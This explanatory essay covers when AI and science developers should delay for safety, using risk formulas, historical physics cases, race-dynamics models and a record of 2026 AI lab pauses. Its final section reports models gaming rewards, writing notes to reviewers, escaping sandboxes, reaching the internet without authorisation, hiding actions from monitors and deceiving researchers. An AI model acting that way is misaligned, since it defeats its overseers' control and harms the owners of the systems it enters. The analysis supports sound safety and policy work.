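The formula changes how developers should use a delay, because checking the safety argument can save more lives than making the system safer. Suppose the system in the example threatens 8 billion people. Making it ten times safer, according to the original argument, would save about 7 lives in expectation. If a second team checked the argument and cut the chance of a flaw from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, that would save about 7,200.

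How much delay 7,200 expected lives justify depends on what people lose by waiting. At $10 million per life, they are worth $72 billion, which could justify years of delay for a physics experiment. But if the technology would stop all of the world's 170,000 daily deaths as soon as it launched, they would justify a delay of only about an hour.

A mistaken estimate can be too high as well as too low, but Ord and colleagues argue that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and plenty of room to rise. Adjusting for possible error matters much less when the estimate is already 10 per cent. The adjustment is therefore more important for a company that claims the risk is negligible than for researchers who already believe it is large.

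A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics lab, had a strong case that its Large Hadron Collider would not create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. Several independent arguments, each with a much less extreme figure, would be more reassuring.

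### The Trinity test

Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could start a chain reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the whole atmosphere. Their calculations suggested that hot air would radiate energy faster than nuclear reactions could replace it, so the reaction would die out.

A later report in the Los Alamos National Laboratory archives, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, gives the argument in detail. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates it to 1946, after the test. Where the three physicists lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very easily. They still found it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they wrote that further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complicated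 and had no satisfactory basis in experiments.

According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, had wanted to proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the limit as one in three million, a ninth as high.

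Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, rejected the estimate of three in a million. He wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) found no way to derive the estimate from the Los Alamos report. When Kent asked Bethe about the number in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did give the number, since he never publicly corrected Buck.

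The limit may therefore have had no influence on the decision, but we can still work out what it would have meant. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The war in Asia and the Pacific was killing more people than that every week. If the test brought peace closer and only people alive at the time counted, removing this risk entirely would have justified a delay of about a week at most. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the expected loss would have been 30 billion lives, which would have justified a much longer delay.

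Even though Bethe was certain, the risk in the formula isn't zero, because he could have been mistaken. In 1954, Los Alamos physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release as much energy as about 6 million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. If the argument against ignition had a one in 1,000 chance of a similar flaw, and a flaw meant a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the risk was about one in a million, below the limit that Nautilus gives. If the chance of a flaw was one in 100, the risk was about ten in a million, above the limit. Measuring how easily nitrogen nuclei react would have been a better use of a delay than repeating the same calculation.

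### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it would create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that could absorb ordinary nuclei and keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to investigate. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found "no reason to delay". They argued mainly that a disaster required four conditions, each of which experts considered unlikely. For example, the strangelet would need a negative charge, because a positive one would repel nuclei. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

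The Moon's survival can set an upper limit on the risk, but it can't prove that the risk is zero. Kent objected to how casually the physicists treated these limits. The panel first wrote that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". With 6 billion people alive, that limit allowed for 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent's criticism, the panel removed the reassurance and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Its most cautious revised limit, about one in 100,000, still allowed for 60,000 expected deaths.

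A second group of physicists calculated an upper limit of one in 50 million on the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth during its planned ten years, and said that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent calculated that this limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths in the first ten years, and up to about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth over 500 million years. He doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

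To find a better limit, Kent started from British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill a handful of people below one in a million. An accident that killed everyone would be about a billion times as bad, so its yearly risk should be far below 10⁻¹⁵. Counting the people who could live over the next billion years lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

These limits are probably too strict to be useful. If the safety argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, meeting the first limit would require the yearly risk to be below 10⁻¹² even if the argument is flawed, and nobody could show that. Kent accepts that strict limits might delay or prevent some interesting experiments, and that society would need to reconsider a limit that proved impossible to apply. He also concedes that his calculation gives little weight to the benefits of research.

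The panel's best defence is that it relied mainly on physical theory, and Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, says that the flaws he found in the Moon argument don't affect the theory. The true risk may well have been zero. But theories change, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined one panel member's reasons for thinking that colliders could not create black holes.

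A limited delay would have been easy to defend. Kent suggests more theoretical work, possibly with cautious preliminary experiments, and wants people without a stake in the project to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. No patients would have died because of the delay. Mainly, discoveries would have come later, and Brookhaven might have lost its lead over CERN. The delay could have ended once independent reviewers had checked the arguments and the agreed experiments had found nothing unexpected.

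### Weitzman's fat tails and Nordhaus's reply

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that cost-benefit analysis can fail when the distribution of outcomes has a *fat tail*, meaning that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Wealth has a fat tail, since some people are a million times as rich as others, but human height has a thin one, since nobody is ten times as tall as average.

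A simple version of his argument uses the formula 7 − 1/c for satisfaction, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's, a 1 in 1,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on. The first outcome is a loss of 9 units of satisfaction, the second 99 and the third 999. The expected loss is therefore

0.09 + 0.099 + 0.0999 + …

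Each further step adds about 0.1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If each step were a hundred times less likely than the one before, the total would be only about 0.1. Weitzman showed that a fat tail can arise simply because people have too little data to rule out extreme outcomes. Society would then be willing to give up almost anything to reduce the risk.

William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that this happens only if the tail is fat enough and satisfaction falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. People would then pay nearly everything they own to avoid even the tiniest chance of losing all consumption, which they clearly don't do. In the example, life at today's consumption is worth 6 units. If nothing can be worse than losing that life, the expected loss is about 0.07 units, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again.

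Nordhaus also argued that society can change course. In his climate model, a ruinous outcome required several things to go wrong together, including a failure to cut emissions after people had learned how bad the problem was. This is a good reply for a danger that grows over decades with visible warning signs, but it is much weaker for an AI that might cause an unrecoverable error soon after launch.

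Weitzman agreed that the loss must have some limit, but said that nobody knows what it is. If counting future lives makes extinction a loss of 6,000 units instead of 6, the most that people should pay to avoid it could be up to a thousand times higher. His argument doesn't require an endless delay, but it does mean that calculating a delay without the worst outcomes, or with a convenient limit on them, may leave out most of what matters. Evidence that rules out the worst outcomes is then worth much more than a better estimate of the average.

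### Precaution applied to AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle to the risk of human extinction from AI and argues that countries have an international obligation to regulate AI. The paper gives the example of a California bill meant to prevent disasters from AI models that did not yet exist. Opponents said the bill would discourage innovation, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

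The precautionary principle can require regulation without requiring a pause. Under the Rio version, a government could require testing and reporting before there is proof that AI is dangerous, and let companies continue their work in the meantime. Only a stronger version would require developers to prove a system safe before launching it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against drastic precautions in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think that if it does, policies designed to contain a superintelligence could make matters worse. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave fewer people working on defences. They prefer making society more resilient to accidents and misuse. Their argument is strong as long as people can survive the first serious failure.

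Some critics object that a sufficiently terrible prediction could stop any project. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises a reward, or threatens a harm, so enormous that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth seems a reason to hand over the money. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Those probabilities come from judgement, not failure records, but the paper points out that the engineers who warned about *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either.

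If the researchers who put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent are even roughly right, expected value alone justifies a delay that removes a large part of it. Precaution makes more difference when a company claims that its system has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Before accepting the claim, a regulator could ask for a second safety argument from people outside the company who rely on different tests.

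Precaution can also support conflicting actions. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) addresses harm to AI systems, since nobody can rule out that some of them have interests of their own. It would apply the precautionary principle when the harm is uncertain, it could be serious or irreversible, and doing nothing is riskier than a proportionate response. A developer who tests a new system under tight restrictions for a year protects people, but may be mistreating the system if it turns out to have interests. Someone has to compare the two risks, and the paper's third condition already requires such a comparison.

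## What if rivals will not wait?

All the calculations so far assume that nobody else launches during the delay. Most developers have competitors, and a less careful one may launch a more dangerous system while the careful developer is still testing. A delay that would be right for a developer working alone can therefore raise the total risk when there are several.

### The chance of being overtaken

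Suppose a careful developer could launch today with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, or spend a year reducing the risk to 10 per cent. A rival that got there first would launch with a 40 per cent risk. If q is the chance that the rival overtakes during that year, the total risk of waiting is

(1 − q) × 10% + q × 40% = 10% + 30% × q.

This is lower than 20 per cent only if q is below one third. In general, waiting lowers the total risk if

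q < (risk now − risk after waiting)/(rival's risk − risk after waiting).

If the rival's system were no riskier than the developer's is today, waiting would lower the risk no matter how likely the rival was to win. If the rival's system had a 90 per cent risk, the developer could accept at most a one in eight chance of being overtaken.

A shorter delay may be worthwhile even when a full year isn't. Suppose the rival has the same chance of launching each month, adding up to one third over the year, and that a year's delay only breaks even. Suppose also that the first three months of safety work cut the risk from 20 to 15 per cent. The rival has about a 10 per cent chance of launching in that time, so the total risk is about 17 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for either launching today or waiting the whole year.

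Developers can also misjudge one another. Suppose two equally careful companies could each cut their risk from 20 to 10 per cent by waiting a year. Each believes that if it waits, there is an even chance that the other will launch first, with a 40 per cent risk. Both therefore calculate that waiting means a 25 per cent risk, so both launch now, and the world faces a 20 per cent risk instead of the 10 per cent it would have faced if they had trusted each other.

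A government may also fear a rival's success. If it considers a rival's safe launch half as bad as a catastrophe, then in the original example it should wait only if the chance of being overtaken is below one in six. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

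### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects how much care developers take. Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

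Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth e × s more than letting a rival win. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(e × n).

At that level, no team gains if it alone changes its safety level, a situation game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With e and μ both at 1, each of two competing teams chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent.

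When μ is higher, ability matters more and cutting corners helps less. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

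Knowing more makes the race more dangerous here because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. When everyone's ability is public, the best team wins with a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a lead of 0.6 means a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a lead of 0.1 means a 90 per cent risk. A team with a larger lead can be more careful because the follower would have to take a risk it doesn't want to take to catch up.

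Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. Their model is a useful warning about close races, but its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that each added unit of safety sets a team back by the same amount, and that teams choose only once, so they cannot slow down when a rival does.

### A loss that everyone shares

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a possible catastrophe may make no difference to whether competitors wait, because everyone suffers the same loss whoever causes it.

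Suppose a successful launch is worth 10 to the company that makes it, and any launch has a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which the company would lose L. Launching is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × L, or 8 − 0.2 × L. If the company stays out and a rival launches with the same risk, the company gets −0.2 × L. Launching is better by 8, however large L is.

This is the reasoning behind "if we don't build it, then they will". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, discusses this argument. It works only if the company's restraint has no effect on the total risk. If staying out lowered the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 19 per cent, perhaps because the rival felt less hurried, the company's expected loss would fall by 0.01 × L. It should then stay out if L is above 800, because even this small reduction in risk would matter more than winning.

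In the example, when L is 100, launching has an expected value of −12 and staying out has an expected value of −20, so companies race for something they expect to harm them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same behaviour in a model where companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the market passes a critical size, companies race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

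They also separate the number of competitors from the resources each one has. Dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts more of them towards speed and raises the risk. Giving every company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the market. Mergers, binding commitments and a cautious publicly run competitor can each help in some circumstances.

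A merger would remove only some of the reasons to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three factors: competition between companies, how they discount the future, and the danger they impose on others. A single company would have no rivals to beat, but it could still be impatient and ignore most of the harm to everyone else.

### Stopping together

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

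In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask what would allow such companies to stop. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed, and each can stop permanently at any time. The hazard rate depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If both stop before a disaster, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have already built.

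Suppose another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent if its rival stood still: 1 per cent from a better product and 2 per cent from taking the rival's customers. The firm gains by continuing as long as the chance of disaster that month is below 3 per cent. A monopolist has no rival's customers to take, so it would stop when the chance reached 1 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, development ends somewhere between the 1 and 3 per cent points. At 3 per cent, either firm can stop without losing customers, because its rival will see this and no longer have a reason to continue.

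The result changes if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops may then fall behind for months, so both may keep going until disaster is certain. If they find out sooner, they do stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they may go somewhat past the upper point.

Each firm may also suspect that its rival is reckless and will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until the disaster happens, even if neither is reckless. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race until the disaster happens. Better monitoring can then make matters worse before it makes them better, because a firm that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops is tempted to wait for that before stopping itself.

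This is consistent with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because the information is of a different kind. Teams in their model learn how capable their rivals are, so they know when to gamble. The firms here learn whether a rival has stopped, which makes it safer for them to stop too. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company had paused without revealing how good its latest model was.

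But even firms that stop together would stop too late for society, because they weigh the danger against their own profits, while people outside the firms have far more to lose. In the example, the firms would continue until the monthly chance of disaster was at least 1 per cent.

### Four ways to pace one country

A government can make companies slow down together, at least within its borders. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four ways the United States could do this. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on controlling the pace of development.

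The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. But researchers could still think of better methods during the pause, and companies might generate training data before it and use it afterwards.

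A second option would require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to certain uses, for example 70 per cent to customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. If a company used that share to improve its products, its competitors could copy its discoveries. The minimums could change as auditors measured the models' abilities.

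Alternatively, companies could wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for their own AI research. This would slow development most when new models were rapidly speeding up work on their successors. It would also delay a model's first opportunity to sabotage that research.

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might require the existential risk from that work to stay below 1 per cent per month. A company could then meet the limit with a safer but less efficient design instead of slowing down. But the estimates would depend on judgement, companies would press the assessors to lower them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

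### One per cent a month

In the project's example, assessors estimate that getting from AI that can do all of a company's programming to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task would take 18 months at full speed. They put the risk of an irreversible AI takeover during that period at 75 per cent. A cap could reduce the risk to around 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. If three companies shared that risk, each would be responsible for roughly 1 per cent a month.

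The length of the dangerous period matters as much as the cap. Three companies that each stayed at exactly 1 per cent a month would reach a combined risk of 40 per cent after about 17 months, and 60 per cent after 30. A monthly limit therefore gives little protection unless the risk stays well below it most of the time or the dangerous period is short.

The project calls its threshold of a 1 per cent monthly risk "enormously high" and compares it with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The hourly risk would be about 14,000 times that limit, and a failure would disempower or kill everyone instead of destroying one aircraft. The project defends the threshold by arguing that AI would be changing so fast that even 1 per cent might be extremely difficult to achieve. The figure is an estimate of what one country could manage in a race, not a standard of acceptable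 safety.

### A ceiling and a deadline

A government that paces its companies promises to keep the danger below a limit and not to delay so long that a rival catches up, but these promises may conflict. In the working paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when the government can keep both. The main inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project's example, so the results show what those judgments imply and don't measure real AI development.

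In the model, a company running at full speed gives 45 per cent of its computing power to customers, 50 per cent to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research. The knowledge that accumulates from safety research lowers the hazard rate of every later AI model. Nobody knows how productive that research is, so Gan first assumes it is productive enough for a year's pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, and then asks what happens if the true productivity is lower.

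Without any safety knowledge, the final and most dangerous model would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, or about a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe within a month. The *ceiling*, or highest hazard rate the government allows, is about 0.049 a month for three companies together. The hazard rate therefore has to fall by a factor of 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

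The government can allow 30 months, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus the year that a rival would need to catch up. If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the minimum doubles to about 34 months, and no policy can satisfy both promises. The same is true whenever productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the assumed level.

This minimum leaves no computing power for building the AI, so a practical plan needs somewhat better research. Gan proposes that the company spend the first year only on safety. Computing power doubles every six months in his model, so by then the company has four times as much. It can repeat the original development schedule with 12.5 per cent of its computing power instead of 50, and use the rest for safety research.

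This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed with the assumed productivity. Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

Customers would get nothing for 30 months. They would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. This loss is surprisingly small because later models are much more useful and have much more computing power. A company might still go bankrupt waiting for those models unless investors or the government supported it. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, a plan that started with 7.5 months of safety work would lose only 4.1 per cent and leave the same 8 per cent risk.

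The result depends heavily on how dangerous the final model is. If the full-speed risk were 10 per cent instead of 75 and the ceiling stayed the same, Gan's formula would give a minimum of about six months instead of 17.2. Gan's model assumes that companies obey and that assessors can measure the hazard. It treats the rival as a fixed deadline, although a real rival might speed up or slow down in response.

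### What each month of lead buys

Gan's formulas also show how the risk could fall as a developer used up more of its lead. The table gives the risk if the company pauses at the start and then follows the original schedule:

| Length of pause | Safety research keeps its usual 5% of computing power | Capability research's share also goes to safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 3 months | 66% | 55% |
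| 6 months | 57% | 37% |
| 12 months | 40% | 15% |

Gan used the 40 per cent figure to set the productivity, so it doesn't independently confirm the AI Futures Project's estimate. The last column shows how much the risk depends on how the company uses the time. Six months of concentrated safety work lower the risk slightly more than a year of research at the usual rate. If safety research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75 per cent, a year of concentrated work would leave a risk of about 38 per cent.

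If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could do harm, because companies would spend longer running dangerous models without learning how to control them. The minimum computing shares would then raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, and a 21-month lag on the models used for research would raise it by about 17.

The best time to use the lead is also uncertain. In Gan's main example, an early pause is best because its lessons protect every later model. After about month 16 of the 18, research at the usual rate is no longer worth the wait. Like Bostrom, the AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when more capable AI can help. Gan's model partly supports this view. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best pause starts in month nine.

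### Should one developer slow down alone?

The case against slowing down alone is that once a developer has used up its lead, it has no lead left to use for safety work. A careful developer that falls behind can no longer test its safety methods on the most capable systems, and may lose influence over the rules others follow. Its customers and researchers may move to less careful companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already warn about falling behind competitors.

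But staying in the race can increase the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that without the careful company, the winner would launch with a 40 per cent risk. The careful company would launch with a 20 per cent risk and has a one-in-four chance of winning. If the others don't change their plans, its staying in lowers the total risk to 35 per cent. If they hurry in response and their risk rises to 50 per cent, the total becomes 42.5 per cent. Staying in does more harm than good once it pushes the others' risk above about 47 per cent.

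The leader also helps its followers. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from algorithms that Americans discovered and from *distillation*, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If a leader's work is quickly copied or stolen, going faster also speeds up its followers, so its lead doesn't grow. If it paused while improving its security, its lead at the most dangerous stage might even grow.

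The overtaking rule gives another reason to doubt that a race justifies hurrying. In the project's figures, the risk is 75 per cent at full speed and 40 per cent with pacing. If a rival's launch would carry a 90 per cent risk, pacing lowers the total risk as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 70 per cent. But a developer that believes waiting would cut its own risk only from 2 to 1 per cent, and that its rival's launch would carry a 40 per cent risk, should wait only if that chance is below about 2.6 per cent. The argument for racing is therefore strongest for developers who are confident in their own safety, so it is important that somebody else checks their risk estimates.

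A country can slow down more freely than a single company, because it can restrain all its companies at once and speed up again if a foreign rival gets close. China might also follow its example. But if China does not, the AI Futures Project thinks slowing down domestically can add at most about a year of development time.

An international agreement could allow much more time for safety work. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Such an agreement would take longer to negotiate and need stronger inspections, since a government can hide computing power more easily than a company can. It could also leave large amounts of computing power unused, which both countries could put into AI development at once if the agreement collapsed.

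## What have AI developers given up for safety so far?

AI developers have so far accepted delays of days or weeks. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted part of their training for safety reasons, and OpenAI cancelled the release of one model. Neither company stopped all its work.

Most of the interruptions affected *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. An *environment* is a set of tasks together with the software that grades the answers. Models often write and run programs at this stage, so they can do damage long before release.

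| What the company did | When (2026) | Why | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discarded three days of training | February | The model was learning to cheat | A restart from an earlier version |
| Anthropic froze changes to its environments | April, for about a month | Faults were arriving faster than staff could fix them | New standards and a fresh check of each repaired environment |
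| OpenAI paused training of models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in | Better isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI held back its largest training run | Until 28 August | The break-in and worrying test results | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests | After the July incidents, until some time in August | Its models had entered real computer systems | New rules for testers |
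| Anthropic paused its riskier environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | The same incidents | A monitor that can stop the model |
| OpenAI paused its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet | Repairs and a block on internet access |
| OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | The model overstepped its instructions in tests | A successor, released on 17 November |

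### OpenAI's August pause

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models for research work in which they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers then reviewed the jobs one by one and let each resume once it met stricter rules. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and tests continued while the largest run stayed on hold.

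OpenAI also slowed down because of Astra, a model it was still developing. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the company's rules, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI suspended any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the company was acting on test results before the model had harmed anyone.

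OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company released the model on 3 September, which was less than four weeks after the August warning. OpenAI acknowledges delaying parts of Astra's development and release but gives no original launch date, so outsiders can't work out how late the model was.

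### Eleven days in September

About three weeks after the largest run restarted, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, then had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents escaped their *sandboxes* (isolated computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. Some of the flaws they used were in open-source software and previously unknown.

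OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this three weeks later. The pause also exposed the limits of the August repairs, because a model still got through after OpenAI had spent weeks separating its research systems from the internet.

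METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on 22 October that an outside pilot review earlier in the year had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

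### A cancelled release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done.

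On either account, the company let bad test results stop a launch before any customer had the model.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks for an improved Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

### Anthropic's freeze and its summer pauses

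Anthropic made its first changes before it had disclosed any break-in. In February, it noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that didn't mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the environments that had taught the model these habits.

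By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its staff could check them. It froze all changes for about a month in April and rebuilt the software behind the environments. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped working on most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

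But Anthropic admits that this work largely did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. On 30 July, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside partner's test system had mistakenly given the models internet access, although the models had been told they had none. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests.

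Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A developer that pauses only after complaints may therefore pause too late.

Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It resumed them after asking testers to set explicit limits for the model, watch it continuously and check that each sandbox was sealed. While the tests are stopped, the company learns less about how dangerous its models are. A short pause to fix the tests makes sense, but a long one could leave a dangerous ability undiscovered.

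Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and was the second of the leading AI developers to disclose a pause in training (Nolan, 2026). By 31 August most reinforcement learning was running again, but some environments were still paused until a person could review them, and others until a better monitor was available.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

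In mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold, the developer's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that plenty of research continued during the slowdown, though a five-minute trial and a month-long training run each count as one experiment.

Anthropic most clearly gave up its engineers' time. If 150 people each spent two months on the security work, that comes to 25 person-years, slightly more than the seL4 team spent on its kernel and formal proof together. The company lost whatever features those engineers would have built, but it also got more reliable systems.

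Releasing a model late can cost a company far more than the salaries it pays during the delay. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing in October. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. The company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and must pay even if it doesn't use them. It also warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less careful competitors.

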